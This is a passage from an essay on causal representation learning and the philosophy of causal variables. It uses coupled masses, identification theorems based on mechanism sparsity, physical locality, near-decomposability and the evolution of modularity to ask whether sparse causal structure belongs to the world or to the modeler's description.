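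Spirtes rejects the argument as a general test. The standard account of interventions does not require anyone to produce them knowingly or reliably. Many variables, such as inflation and gross domestic product, do not occupy separate regions. A drug given to lower one kind of cholesterol might lower the total and leave the difference between the two kinds unchanged. With the masses, tapping one acts on one position and both modes, whereas jolting the whole table pushes the masses equally and so acts only on the sum.

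Simplicity does not settle the choice either, although $A\to B$ is simpler than the cycle. For the two particles, the laws of motion are equally simple in both descriptions, since every variable keeps its value. The positions have the advantage only because they started out independent. If $C$ and $D$ had started out independent, the positions would be correlated instead. For the masses, the dynamics are simpler in the modes, but a change to a wall spring is simpler in the positions.

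Eberhardt examines both criteria, intervention and simplicity, in *Green and grue causal variables*. His extension of Spirtes's result covers linear structural equation models, where each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus an error. The errors in his models stay constant while the system settles into equilibrium. He does not know whether the same results hold for models that draw new errors at every time step.

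Even the meaning of acting on a single variable can depend on which other variables are in the model. Raising the sum $s$ by 1 moves both masses by 0.5 if the other variable is $d$ and stays fixed. If the other variable is $x_2$ and stays fixed, only the first mass moves, by 1. A model that contained only $s$ would not distinguish these actions. Spirtes makes the same point with total cholesterol, which can be raised in several ways that affect the heart differently, and he adds that nothing in a randomized experiment would reveal the ambiguity. Dong proposes that an intervention is well-defined only if the effect of interest is well-defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it. "Raise the sum by 1" fails that test if the effect of interest is how the first mass later moves.

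Looking inside a system may not settle whether an intervention acts on only one variable. Janzing and Garrido Mejia imagine a box with knobs on the outside and a window showing the arms and hinges that the knobs move. Four numbers fix the state of the device, for instance the horizontal and vertical position of one hinge and two angles, but other sets of four would also fix it. Whether a knob acts on just one of the four numbers depends on the set chosen, even for someone who sees exactly how the knob moves the arms. Janzing and Garrido Mejia object to avoiding the question by treating the knobs as the only things anybody intervenes on, because this gives up on a causal understanding of what happens inside the box.

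### Variables that always exist

Two mathematical results show that variables without any interactions exist under very weak conditions. Finding a sparse description of a system is therefore less informative than it would be if most systems had none.

The flow-box theorem shows that any system that changes smoothly and deterministically can be described, near any state that is not an equilibrium, with variables of which one grows at a constant rate and the rest stay constant. This applies to a model with a million strongly interacting variables as well as to the two masses.

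For the masses, one can write these variables down. The full state consists of four numbers, because predicting the motion requires both positions and both velocities. The quantities $\dot s^2+s^2$ and $\dot d^2+2d^2$, which are proportional to the energies of the two modes, stay constant. The phase of the sum mode, which is its position in its cycle expressed as an angle, grows at rate 1. The phase of the difference mode grows at rate $\sqrt2$, so subtracting $\sqrt2$ times the sum mode's phase from it gives a fourth number, which stays constant. As long as both modes are moving, these four numbers determine the state, and none of them acts on another.

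The theorem guarantees straightened variables only near a given state. The fourth number, for instance, has no consistent value over the whole motion, because the sum's phase returns to its starting point after a full cycle, but $\sqrt2$ times a full turn is not a whole number of turns. The theorem also doesn't apply at equilibrium, where the frequencies of small oscillations, 1 and $\sqrt2$ for the masses, are the same in all smoothly related variables. Finding the straightened variables generally amounts to solving the equations of motion, so they are of little use for predicting the motion.

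The Darmois construction does something similar for probability distributions. Replace the first variable by its percentile, replace the second by its percentile among cases with the same value of the first, and continue in this way:

$$U_1=F(X_1),\quad U_2=F(X_2\mid X_1),\quad\dots,\quad U_n=F(X_n\mid X_1,\dots,X_{n-1})$$

Here $F$ is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a value at or below the one observed. Each $U_i$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the earlier ones are, so the $U_i$ are jointly independent. If the original variables have a joint density that is positive everywhere, the $U_i$ also determine them.

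The result is not unique. Suppose the two masses sit in a warm gas whose random knocks give their positions a joint Gaussian distribution, with variance 0.75 each and covariance 0.25. The construction yields the percentiles of $x_1$ and $x_2-x_1/3$ if it starts from the first mass, and those of $x_2$ and $x_1-x_2/3$ if it starts from the second. The modes $s$ and $d$ are also independent. These are three different pairs of independent variables for the same distribution, and the distribution gives no reason to prefer any of them.

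Spirtes reaches a similar conclusion about linear Gaussian systems. Every such system has infinitely many sets of variables that satisfy the assumption that causally unconnected variables are independent, so the assumption has no empirical content in these cases. But if the independent sources of a linear system are not Gaussian and the modeler allows only linear changes of variables, the independent components are unique except for their order and scale. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) proposes using such components to detect badly defined variables, which can mislead standard methods of causal search.

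The Darmois construction also requires continuous variables. Two binary variables have four combinations of values, and there are only 24 ways to relabel them. In the first environment of the earlier two-variable example, the combinations have probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40. A relabelling could make the variables independent only if two of these probabilities had the same product as the other two, and no pairing satisfies this. Spirtes likewise notes that the assumption about unconnected variables does restrict the possible associations between binary variables.

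A modeler can just as easily make a shift sparse by adding a variable that labels the environment and drawing an arrow from it to every variable whose mechanism differs between environments. Only the label's distribution then changes, however many mechanisms changed before. The graph becomes denser, though, because it gains an arrow for each of those mechanisms.

Smoothness, continuity or an added label is enough to guarantee that sparse variables exist, so we learn nothing about a system from the fact that it has them. This is why theorems that identify latent variables from sparsity need further assumptions.

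### What no change of variables can alter

In all these constructions the modeler fits the variables to one flow or one distribution. Finding variables that work for several at once is much harder. After the first wall spring stiffens, the masses again have modes that do not interact, because every symmetric stiffness matrix becomes diagonal in suitable variables. But the modes are different, and the slower one is now proportional to $x_1+1.22\,x_2$ instead of $x_1+x_2$, because the first mass, with its stiffer spring, moves less.

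A single set of variables makes several symmetric matrices diagonal only if every two of them commute, meaning that $AB=BA$. The reason is short. Changing variables by an invertible matrix $T$ turns $A$ into $TAT^{-1}$ and $B$ into $TBT^{-1}$, and therefore turns $AB-BA$ into

$$T(AB-BA)T^{-1}$$

This is zero only if $AB-BA$ was zero. Diagonal matrices commute, so matrices that do not commute cannot all be made diagonal by the same change of variables. Conversely, symmetric matrices that commute share a set of variables in which all of them are diagonal.

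The original stiffness matrix commutes with the one after the coupling spring stiffens, and the modes serve for both. It does not commute with the matrix $K'$ after the first wall spring stiffens:

$$KK'-K'K=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.1\\-0.1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

No single set of linear combinations of the positions removes the interactions in both of these environments. This is a fact about the pair of environments and does not depend on the variables used in the calculation.

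Similarly, if several flows point in linearly independent directions at some state, one set of variables can straighten all of them near that state if and only if every two of them commute. Two flows commute if following one for a while and then the other always leads to the same state as following them in the opposite order.

This requires more than a shared set of modes. The difference mode oscillates at frequency $\sqrt2$ with the original coupling spring and at $\sqrt{2.4}$ with the stiffer one. Running one motion for a minute and then the other for a minute generally gives a different final state from the reverse order, so the two flows do not commute, although their stiffness matrices do. The mode variables stay uncoupled in both environments, but no single choice of variables can turn both motions into a steady drift.

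Commuting matrices rule out interactions, but they do not guarantee sparse changes. If both wall springs stiffen by 0.2, the new stiffness matrix commutes with the old one. But the change is 0.2 times the identity matrix, which is the same in all variables, so both equations change whichever two linear combinations the modeler picks as variables. In general, the fewest equations a change can affect, over all such choices, is the rank of the matrix of changes (the number of its linearly independent rows). Stiffening one spring is a change of rank one, so some pair of variables always confines it to a single equation, and finding such a pair for one change is no achievement.

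With all three springs, no pair of linear combinations can have a 1 in every row of the table above. Each spring pulls along one direction in the plane of positions: $(1,0)$ for the first wall spring, $(0,1)$ for the second and $(1,-1)$ for the coupling spring. Stiffening a spring changes a single equation only if its direction lies along an axis of the new variables, and two variables have only two axes for the three directions. The forces avoid this limit only because they are additional variables.

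Conversely, a suitable set of changes can determine the variables. If each wall spring sometimes stiffens alone and the coupling spring never changes, the positions are the only pair of linear variables, up to order and units, for which each change affects only one equation. If only the coupling spring ever changes, one variable has to be the sum, but the other can be any variable independent of it. If the two variables must also not interact, the second has to be the difference.

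The realist can now claim that the changes that actually happen to a system are all sparse in one modest set of variables. Unlike the claim that sparse variables exist, this one could be false. Its truth depends on which parts of the system change, as well as on the masses and springs at any one time. With the same three springs, the positions are the better variables if the wall springs vary, and the sum is better if the coupling spring varies. A defender of the relational position will stress that dependence. A realist can answer that it is also a fact about the world which springs wear out, but must then find out which ones do before calling either pair of variables the right one.

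## What sparsity-based identification theorems assume and prove

A learner that sees only a film of the two masses has to find both the variables and the interactions between them. Identification theorems give conditions under which a learner with unlimited data would succeed. In some of these theorems, the decisive condition is that the learner prefers few arrows or few changes.

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, proved what they believe is the first such theorem for latent variables. Their running example is a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball, and the latents $z^t$ are the horizontal positions of these three objects at time $t$. Someone steers the robot by remote control. The learner sees the commands $a^t$ and the camera images

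$$x^t=f(z^t)+n^t$$

where $n^t$ is noise and the decoder $f$ turns positions into pixels. The learner knows how many latents there are, but neither their values nor $f$. The decoder must be smooth and invertible, so that an image without noise determines the latents.

Two graphs describe the dynamics. $G^z$ has an arrow from one latent to another if the past of the first directly affects the present of the second. $G^a$ has an arrow from each action to every latent it directly affects. In the example, the tree affects the robot and the ball because both can bump into it, the robot affects the ball, and the commands directly affect only the robot. The latents at time $t$ must be independent of one another given the past, so none can affect another instantaneously. In *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2026), Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues defend this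 assumption by arguing that no effect travels faster than light, but they admit that it can fail when the time steps are long. Their version of the theorem drops the original restriction to one family of distributions.

These assumptions do not yet determine the latents. Suppose there are two latents, and the expected next value of each is 0.5 times its own current value plus 0.2 times the other's. Both have Gaussian noise of equal variance, and a single action pushes only the first. $G^z$ then has four arrows, counting those from each latent to itself, and $G^a$ has one. As with the masses, a learner could instead use the sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. Each of these depends only on its own past, with coefficients 0.7 and 0.3, but the action now pushes both, so each graph has two arrows. A decoder that first undoes the change of variables produces exactly the same distribution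 of images. This is a small case of an example that Lachapelle and colleagues use to show that a dense latent graph and a diagonal one can fit the same data.

### Why a sparse graph limits mixing

Suppose a learned model with decoder $\hat f$ fits the data perfectly. The map $v=f^{-1}\circ\hat f$ takes the learned latents to the true ones, and the theorem's task is to show that $v$ does no more than reorder the latents and rescale each separately. A perfect fit implies that the two models' densities for the latents are related by

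$$\hat p(z^t\mid z^{<t},a^{<t})=p\big(v(z^t)\mid v(z^{<t}),a^{<t}\big)\,|\det Dv(z^t)|$$

where $Dv$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $v$. Taking logarithms and differentiating, first by a current latent and then by an action, removes the determinant, which does not depend on the action. What remains is

$$\hat H_{j\ell}=\sum_i \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \hat z_j}\,H_{i\ell}$$

Here $H_{i\ell}$ is the second derivative of the true log density with respect to latent $i$ and action $\ell$, and $\hat H_{j\ell}$ is its learned counterpart. $H_{i\ell}$ is zero if $G^a$ has no arrow from action $\ell$ to latent $i$, because conditional independence makes the log density a sum with one term per latent.

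The assumption of sufficient influence prevents the terms on the right from cancelling. It requires each action to affect the latents it reaches in enough different proportions to span every direction among them. For example, an action of size $a$ could shift one latent by $a$ and another by $a^2$. A small change in the action moves only the first latent when $a=0$, but moves both in the proportion 1 to 2 when $a=1$. If the action shifted both latents by $a$, the assumption would fail. The sum and difference of the latents would then need only one arrow from the action, while the true latents need two.

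Since $v$ is invertible, $Dv$ has a nonzero determinant, so we can number the learned latents so that every $\partial v_i/\partial\hat z_i$ is nonzero. Given sufficient influence, every arrow of the true $G^a$ then reappears in the learned one, which therefore has at least as many arrows. By the sparsity condition, it has no more, so the two graphs coincide, and any mixing that would create an extra arrow is impossible. True latent $i$ therefore cannot depend on learned latent $j$ if some action has an arrow to $i$ but not to $j$. If there is such an action for every ordered pair, all the mixing disappears. A similar argument works for the arrows in $G^z$, assuming the past latents have sufficient influence.

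In practice nobody knows how many arrows the true graph has, so the learner penalizes each arrow or caps the total, and looks for the sparsest graph that still fits the data.

### Actions that always hit the same pair

Suppose every command moves both the robot and the ball, in varying proportions. Then every command also moves any mixture of the two positions. The true latents have no fewer arrows than their mixtures, so the sparsity penalty doesn't favor the true latents. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) shows what a learner can still recover in such cases. The guarantees below are for three latents, when past values don't help identify them.

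| Latents that the three actions reach | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | Each latent separately |
| {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | Each latent separately |
| {1, 2}, {1, 2}, {3} | Latent 3 separately, latents 1 and 2 only as a pair |
| {1}, {1, 2}, {3} | Latents 1 and 3 separately, but the learned latent 2 may contain some of latent 1 |

The graphical criterion, which guarantees that the learner recovers every latent separately, also uses the arrows between latents. Writing $\mathbf{Pa}$ for parents and $\mathbf{Ch}$ for children in the two graphs, it requires for every latent $i$ that

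$$\Big(\bigcap_{j\in\mathbf{Ch}^z_i}\mathbf{Pa}^z_j\Big)\cap\Big(\bigcap_{j\in\mathbf{Pa}^z_i}\mathbf{Ch}^z_j\Big)\cap\Big(\bigcap_{\ell\in\mathbf{Pa}^a_i}\mathbf{Ch}^a_\ell\Big)=\{i\}$$

In words, no other latent affects everything that $i$ affects, responds to everything that $i$ responds to, and receives every action that $i$ receives. The scene with the tree satisfies this condition even without commands, because each object's position depends on its own past and no two objects affect each other. If the robot starts following the ball, the two affect each other, and the dynamics alone can no longer separate them. The two masses also affect each other, through their mutual pull, so this case is not unusual.

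The criterion depends on whether the actions distinguish the latents, and less on sparsity than the theorem's name suggests. If there are ten latents and ten actions, and each action reaches all but one latent, with a different latent left out each time, the criterion holds even though ninety of the hundred possible arrows are present. Conversely, a single command that reaches only the robot gives the sparsest $G^a$ with any arrow, but by itself it guarantees only the robot's position.

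### Counting changed conditionals

Perry and colleagues use a similar preference where the variables are already known and only the graph is missing. Their Mechanism Shift Score goes through all pairs of environments and counts the conditional distributions that differ:

$$\mathrm{MSS}(G)=\sum_{j}\sum_{e<e'}\mathbf 1\big[P^{e}(X_j\mid\mathbf{PA}^G_j)\neq P^{e'}(X_j\mid\mathbf{PA}^G_j)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two distributions differ and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf{PA}^G_j$ are the parents of $X_j$ in the candidate graph $G$. The method selects the graph with the lowest score.

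The earlier two-variable example had two environments, which differed only in $P(X)$. We can add a third in which $P(X=1)$ is 0.5 again but $P(Y=1\mid X=1)$ is 0.7 instead of 0.9.

| Environments compared | Changes under $X\to Y$ | Changes under $Y\to X$ |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1 | 2 |
| First and third | 1 | 2 |
| Second and third | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 |

The true graph has the lower score, 4 against 6. The method compares environments in pairs because counting only the conditionals that vary somewhere among the three environments would give both graphs a score of 2.

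Under faithfulness, no graph can score below the true one. If the mechanism of $X_j$ changes, then the distribution of $X_j$ changes whichever other variables one conditions on, so every change counted under the true graph is also counted under a wrong one. The two graphs tie if the wrong one adds no further changes. This always happens if no mechanism changes, or if all of them change between every pair of environments.

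Perry and colleagues bound the probability that the true graph wins outright. They start from the $M$ graphs that imply the same conditional independences as the true one, which a single environment cannot tell apart. If every mechanism differs between any two environments with the same probability $\rho$, independently of the others, then with $n$ environments

$$\Pr[\text{the true graph alone scores lowest}]\ \ge\ 1-M\big(1-\rho(1-\rho)\big)^{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}$$

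For three variables with an arrow between every pair, $M=6$. The bound reaches 95% with 34 environments if $\rho=0.5$ and with 102 if $\rho$ is 0.1 or 0.9, since swapping $\rho$ and $1-\rho$ doesn't change the bound. Fewer environments may be enough in practice.

The guarantee also assumes that the environments share one graph and that any hidden confounder stays fixed within each environment. Perry and colleagues call sparsity hard to verify and describe the sparse mechanism shift as "a *hypothesis* regarding causal systems, not a fact". They add that the score can still work when all mechanisms change, if only a few changes are large enough to detect. In that case, the sparsity depends partly on the sample size and the statistical test.

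### Weaker assumptions

Recent work relaxes many of the conditions in these theorems. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement* already drops the requirement that the graphical criterion hold, and predicts which latents will stay mixed when it fails. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) extends the theory from observed actions to auxiliary variables that the learner has to infer, such as the unknown parameters of a dynamical system. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) identifies whole subspaces, so a factor can span several dimensions.

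*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) recovers a causal graph among the latents without assuming a fixed form for the decoder. It does assume additive noise and faithfulness. Each recovered latent may still be mixed with some of its parents.

The identification result in *CausalWAM* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) requires neither interventions nor dependence over time. The paper studies robots that learn from demonstrations, where the arrows run from the latents to the demonstrated action. A robot stacking blocks should act on the positions of the blocks and ignore the tablecloth, even though predicting the next image requires both. Without a sparsity constraint, the paper proves only that each component of the learned action depends on at least as many latents as the true one. With the constraint, the latents that drive the action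 are identifiable as a block, even if correlated with the rest. The constraint also raised overall success rates in simulated tasks and on a real robot arm. But the version for real robots applies it to pieces of the model's internal representation and by default also keeps an unrestricted path to the action, so those results show that the constraint is useful, but not that the robot found the true latents.

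Each of these results replaces one restriction with another. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a survey of this field, states the general condition: changes across environments can identify a representation if the model restricts what may change.

### Finding the truth or the shortest description

The theorems prove that if latents of the assumed kind generated the data, a sparse enough model that fits the data will recover them. The proofs don't show that such latents exist. Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the existence of a true decoder the basis for defining what it means to separate the latents. Simulations can't show it either. In the 2021 experiments, the model with the right amount of penalty recovered ten latents far better than competing methods did, but the experimenters had generated the data with sparse graphs.

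On the realist reading, the sparsity assumption is true of the world, and the penalty leads the learner to the real variables. On the descriptive reading, the learner returns the description that fits the data with the fewest arrows, and it would do so regardless of what produced the data. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) suits the descriptive reading, since it writes mechanism sparsity as a penalty term that biases learning towards local and modular mechanisms.

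The linear example from the start of this section shows how the readings can lead to different choices of latents. The true latents need five arrows in total and the modes need four, so a learner that counts every arrow chooses the modes. A learner that counts only arrows from actions chooses the true latents, which need one such arrow while the modes need two. The first learner's choice does not contradict the theorem, because linear dynamics violate the assumption of sufficient influence for the past latents. But a modeler who sees only the images has no independent way to check that assumption. If the record also included two more actions, each pushing a single true latent, the true latents would need seven arrows and the modes eight. Even the learner that counts every arrow would then choose the true latents, although the dynamics would be the same.

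We cannot tell which of the two readings is correct from the data used for fitting, because all the models compared using the penalty predict those data equally well. If even the sparsest graph that fits is dense, no sparse latents of the assumed kind exist, but finding a sparse graph that fits is consistent with both readings.

New actions are a better test. If the learned latents correspond to separate parts of the system, new actions should also affect only a few of them, which need not be true of a description that is merely short for the old actions. In the linear example, if a learner had chosen the modes after one action, a push on the second latent would reveal the mistake, because it moves both modes. But a push that moves both true latents equally would move only one mode, so the tester again has to choose the actions in advance, and for reasons other than sparsity.

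Lachapelle and colleagues cite two studies, one on single-cell biology and one on synthetic video, in which models with sparse mechanisms adapted faster to unseen interventions. This is some evidence that sparsity belongs to the world, though a good short description could also adapt quickly to new interventions that resemble the old ones.

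## Physical locality and near-decomposability

Physics gives a reason to expect sparse interactions before anyone fits a model. If things influence one another directly only when they are near, or with a strength that falls with distance, then a variable describing one thing should depend directly on only a few others. This is strong evidence for the realist view that sparsity belongs to the world, since nobody chose physical laws such as gravity to make causal graphs simple. But several further facts are needed to get from a law about forces to a claim about variables, and for some variables the inference fails.

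### From forces to independent variables

Weinberger, Williams and Woodward's *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation* collects the physical facts that make so many things independent of one another. Two of the four fundamental forces, the weak and the strong, fall off exponentially with distance, so beyond the size of an atom only gravity and electromagnetism matter. (Inside a proton the strong force between quarks grows with distance, but that has no effect on anything larger.) Gravity and electromagnetism fall off more slowly, as a power of the distance.

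A force that weakens with distance does not by itself make distant bodies negligible. In evenly filled space, the number of bodies at about a given distance grows with the square of that distance, which exactly offsets an inverse-square force, so distant bodies could together matter as much as near ones. Electrical forces between distant objects nearly cancel because ordinary objects contain almost equal amounts of positive and negative charge. Gravity has no negative charge to cancel it, but it is very weak. A 70-kilogram person standing a metre from a coffee cup on a desk pulls on the cup with about one two-billionth of the earth's force. Unless she bumps the desk, her position and the cup's are independent for all practical purposes.

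Interactions can also destroy correlations. Two gas molecules leave a collision with correlated momenta, but each soon hits other molecules, and after a few collisions the correlation has almost disappeared.

Weinberger and colleagues use two bodies orbiting a heavy star to show how this leads to a sparse graph. The star's pull dominates the motion of both bodies, and any other influence on a body goes into that body's error term. If the bodies are far apart, the error terms are independent. The graph then needs an arrow from the star to each body and none between the bodies. It satisfies the causal Markov condition, which requires that each variable, given its direct causes, be independent of everything except its effects.

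Quantum theories contain a similar condition, the cluster decomposition principle. If two groups of particles collide in laboratories far apart, with outcomes $a$ and $b$, the principle requires that

$$P(a,b)=P(a)\,P(b)$$

Any correlation between particles within one group must come from their past interactions. Weinberger and colleagues report that the principle holds if and only if the forces between particles fall off fast enough with distance. The principle assumes a division into particles, and whether quantum theory itself determines that division is a separate question.

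Independence depends on the initial conditions as well as the laws. Maxwell's equations allow light waves to converge on a lamp from all sides, but nobody expects to see this, because the distant sources would have to be matched to one another in advance. Locality limits how quickly and strongly things can become correlated, but they must also start out more or less uncorrelated. Janzing and colleagues postulated a similar independence between initial states and dynamical laws.

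### Few terms in the energy

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, count how much simpler locality makes a probability distribution. They define a Hamiltonian, the physicist's name for the energy of a system as a function of its state, by $H(\mathbf x)=-\ln p(\mathbf x)$, and expand it in powers of the variables:

$$H(\mathbf x)=a+\sum_i b_i x_i+\sum_{i\le j}c_{ij}\,x_ix_j+\text{terms of degree 3 and higher}$$

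In physics, the expansion of the Hamiltonian typically stops at degree 2 to 4, and for the standard model it stops at 4. One reason is that a low-order polynomial approximates any smooth function well near a given point. Another, from renormalization theory, is that higher-order terms tend to become negligible when one observes only large-scale variables. Locality then makes almost all of the remaining coefficients zero, because only neighbours share a term.

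Lin and colleagues consider the air pressures that a microphone records at $n$ successive moments. For 1,000 moments, a general Hamiltonian of degree 2 has 501,501 coefficients. If only neighbouring moments interact, it has a few thousand, and if the interaction is also the same at all times, it has three.

A Hamiltonian of degree 2 can still contain a term for every one of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 moments, so low order alone doesn't prevent each moment from interacting with all 999 others. Locality does, by restricting interactions to nearby moments. Since $p=e^{-H}$, the distribution of one variable given all the rest depends only on the terms that contain it, and therefore only on its neighbours. These interactions have no direction, so the arrows of a causal graph must come from something else, such as the order of events in time.

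The result holds for the variables in which physicists write the Hamiltonian, such as the magnetization at each point of a grid. Lin and colleagues warn that if some variables are discarded, or only generic functions of them are observed, the outcome "will generally be a mess". On a square grid, discarding one site generally leaves its four neighbours interacting directly with one another. Mixing variables has the same effect, as happened with the modes of the two masses when a wall spring stiffened. A realist who appeals to locality must also claim that the quantities at each place are the right variables, or that the variables of interest are close enough to them.

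Physical interactions in a scene are local, but a photograph can lose that structure because a camera does not record one variable per place in the scene. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) accept that locality and symmetry reflect facts about the world, but doubt that simple Hamiltonians explain why neural networks classify images so well. They cite a series of photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park, in which the correlations between pixels followed a power law, so there was no typical distance beyond which pixels stopped being related. Two pixels far apart may show the same rock, while two adjacent ones may show a branch and a hill a mile behind it. Batterman and Woodward also argue that telling dogs from cats requires correlations among more than two pixels at once, which are likely to be complicated functions.

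A price has no location, and a national product adds up transactions from an entire country. A change in the price of wheat in Chicago can move the price in Rotterdam within seconds. The signal travels through cables and obeys physical locality along the way, but an economic model leaves out the cables, so in the model one price depends directly on the other. Since traders can connect any two markets like this, distance puts no useful limit on how many prices a given price depends on. A price may still depend on only a few others, but physical locality is no reason to expect that.

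### Fast within groups, slow between them

Herbert Simon's idea of near-decomposability does not need a notion of distance, so it could apply to prices as well as particles. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Simon and Ando (1961) studied systems whose interaction matrix is close to zero outside blocks along the diagonal. Such a system behaves like a set of independent subsystems, one per block, plus an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem.

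Take four metal blocks in two pairs, with temperatures $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the first pair and $x_3$ and $x_4$ in the second. Heat flows between any two blocks in proportion to the difference in their temperatures:

$$\dot x_i=\sum_{j\ne i} w_{ij}\,(x_j-x_i)$$

The coupling $w_{ij}$ is 1 within a pair and 0.01 between any block of one pair and any block of the other. Subtracting the equation for $x_2$ from the one for $x_1$ gives

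$$\frac{d}{dt}(x_1-x_2)=-2.02\,(x_1-x_2)$$

and the same holds for $x_3-x_4$. The difference between the averages of the two pairs shrinks at a rate of only 0.04, and the overall average never changes. The blocks within a pair therefore reach a common temperature about fifty times faster than the pairs do.

Suppose all four blocks start at the same temperature and someone heats the first by 4 degrees. The table gives the rise in each block's temperature.

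| Time | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.89 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Up to about time 2, one can treat the pairs as isolated from each other. This predicts a rate of 2 within each pair, close to the true rate of 2.02. Later, the individual blocks no longer matter, and the averages of the two pairs are enough. The equation for these averages is exact in this symmetric example but is usually an approximation. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, derived how its accuracy depends on the strength of the coupling between groups and on properties of the groups themselves.

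Strictly speaking, the graph of this system is not sparse, because every block acts on every other. Arrows disappear only when someone chooses a time scale and a threshold below which effects are ignored. The separation into pairs is also a matter of degree. With a coupling of $c$ between the pairs, the fast rate is $2+2c$ and the slow one is $4c$. At $c=0.1$, each pair settles internally only 5.5 times faster than the two pairs equalize with each other. At $c=1$, all three rates are 4, so the blocks no longer form distinct groups.

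The gap in rates is more useful to a realist than the graph, because it does not depend on the coordinates. The rates are eigenvalues of the interaction matrix $A$, and a change of variables that turns $A$ into $TAT^{-1}$ leaves them unchanged, so no such redescription can create or remove the gap between 2.02 and 0.04.

The grouping, however, depends on the coordinates. A rotation of the four variables can give a system with the same rates in which every variable acts on every other with a magnitude between about 0.2 and 0.8, some of the couplings are negative, and no group is close to isolated. The system has a fast and a slow part in both descriptions, but blocks 1 and 2 belong together only when we describe it in terms of blocks, and that choice needs a reason. Locality provides one here, because each block occupies its own place and one could saw the pairs apart. If the variables were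 four prices, the reason would have to come from something other than locality.

### How groups might come about

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) gave a general argument for why complex things should consist of parts. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of 1,000 pieces, and phone calls keep interrupting them. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart when he puts it down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces, then combines ten of these into a larger unit, and ten of those into a watch. She has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but an interruption undoes only the one she is working on.

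Suppose each step has a 1 in 100 chance of being interrupted. Tempus then finishes about 43 of every million watches he starts and needs about 2.3 million steps for each finished watch. Hora completes nine out of ten of the assemblies she starts and needs about 1,170 steps per watch. Simon concludes that whether complex forms evolve from simple elements depends critically on how many stable intermediate forms there are.

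This explains why things have parts, but not why the parts interact weakly once they are together. The gears of a finished watch have to turn one another no matter how the watchmaker assembled them. An explanation of near-decomposability has to cover how the system works as well as how it was put together.

Biologists have looked for an explanation of modularity in simulated evolution, where a program randomly alters a population of networks and copies the ones that best perform some task. When the task stays constant, the networks usually become tangled. Kashtan and Alon showed in 2005 that logic circuits evolve into modules, one for each subtask, if the task keeps changing but always combines the same subtasks. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later found a version simple enough to solve mathematically, in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009). This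 explanation assumes that the environment already changes in a modular way, and attributes the sparse interactions inside the organism to that structure.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, got the same result without a changing task. They evolved networks to detect whether the left and right halves of a simulated eight-pixel retina both showed an object. In one treatment, selection depended only on performance. In the other, it also penalized the sum of the connections' squared lengths, although this penalty applied only a quarter of the time. After 25,000 generations, they measured modularity by a score $Q$, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network.

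| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials in which left and right inputs fell in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations needed to adapt when "both halves" became "either half" | 65 | 3 |

The networks penalized for connections adapted faster to the new task because it had the same subtasks as the old one. Their modularity came from having few connections, not from selection for adaptability, since the task had been constant until then. Even on a task that required information from all eight pixels, the penalized networks were more modular than the others. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results, so the modularity did not depend much on distance. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues,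 2015) found that penalizing connections also makes networks hierarchical, with modules inside modules.

There are several rival explanations for sparseness and modularity in biological systems. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* attributes sparseness to the way mutations work. If a mutation multiplies the strength of an interaction by a random number, an interaction near zero tends to stay there, whereas a mutation that adds a random number makes it drift away from zero. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, modules arise when one genotype has to produce a new pattern of gene activity while keeping its old ones. But in the simulated host and parasite populations of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters tested.

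Evidence from real organisms is weaker. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, by Parter and colleagues, reported that bacteria from more variable habitats have more modular metabolisms. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (Takemoto, 2013) repeated the analysis on 115 bacteria. The correlation was 0.31 with an early version of the database of metabolic reactions, close to the original finding, but $-0.03$ with the latest version. Missing reactions probably explain the earlier result.

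A modeler's choices also affect what counts as modular here. Takemoto follows the usual practice of deleting "currency" metabolites such as water and ATP before looking for modules, and calls this step crucial. These molecules take part in so many reactions that keeping them would connect almost everything in the network. There are good biochemical reasons for leaving them out, but a defender of the descriptive position will point out that metabolism cannot run without them.

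I don't expect one explanation to cover all these cases, and a realist does not need one. If connections use energy, or if stable parts survive interruptions, then sparse interactions have causes that existed before anyone modeled them. But these explanations limit the realist's claim, because they predict sparsity only where the relevant pressure exists.

### The argument from successful causal inference

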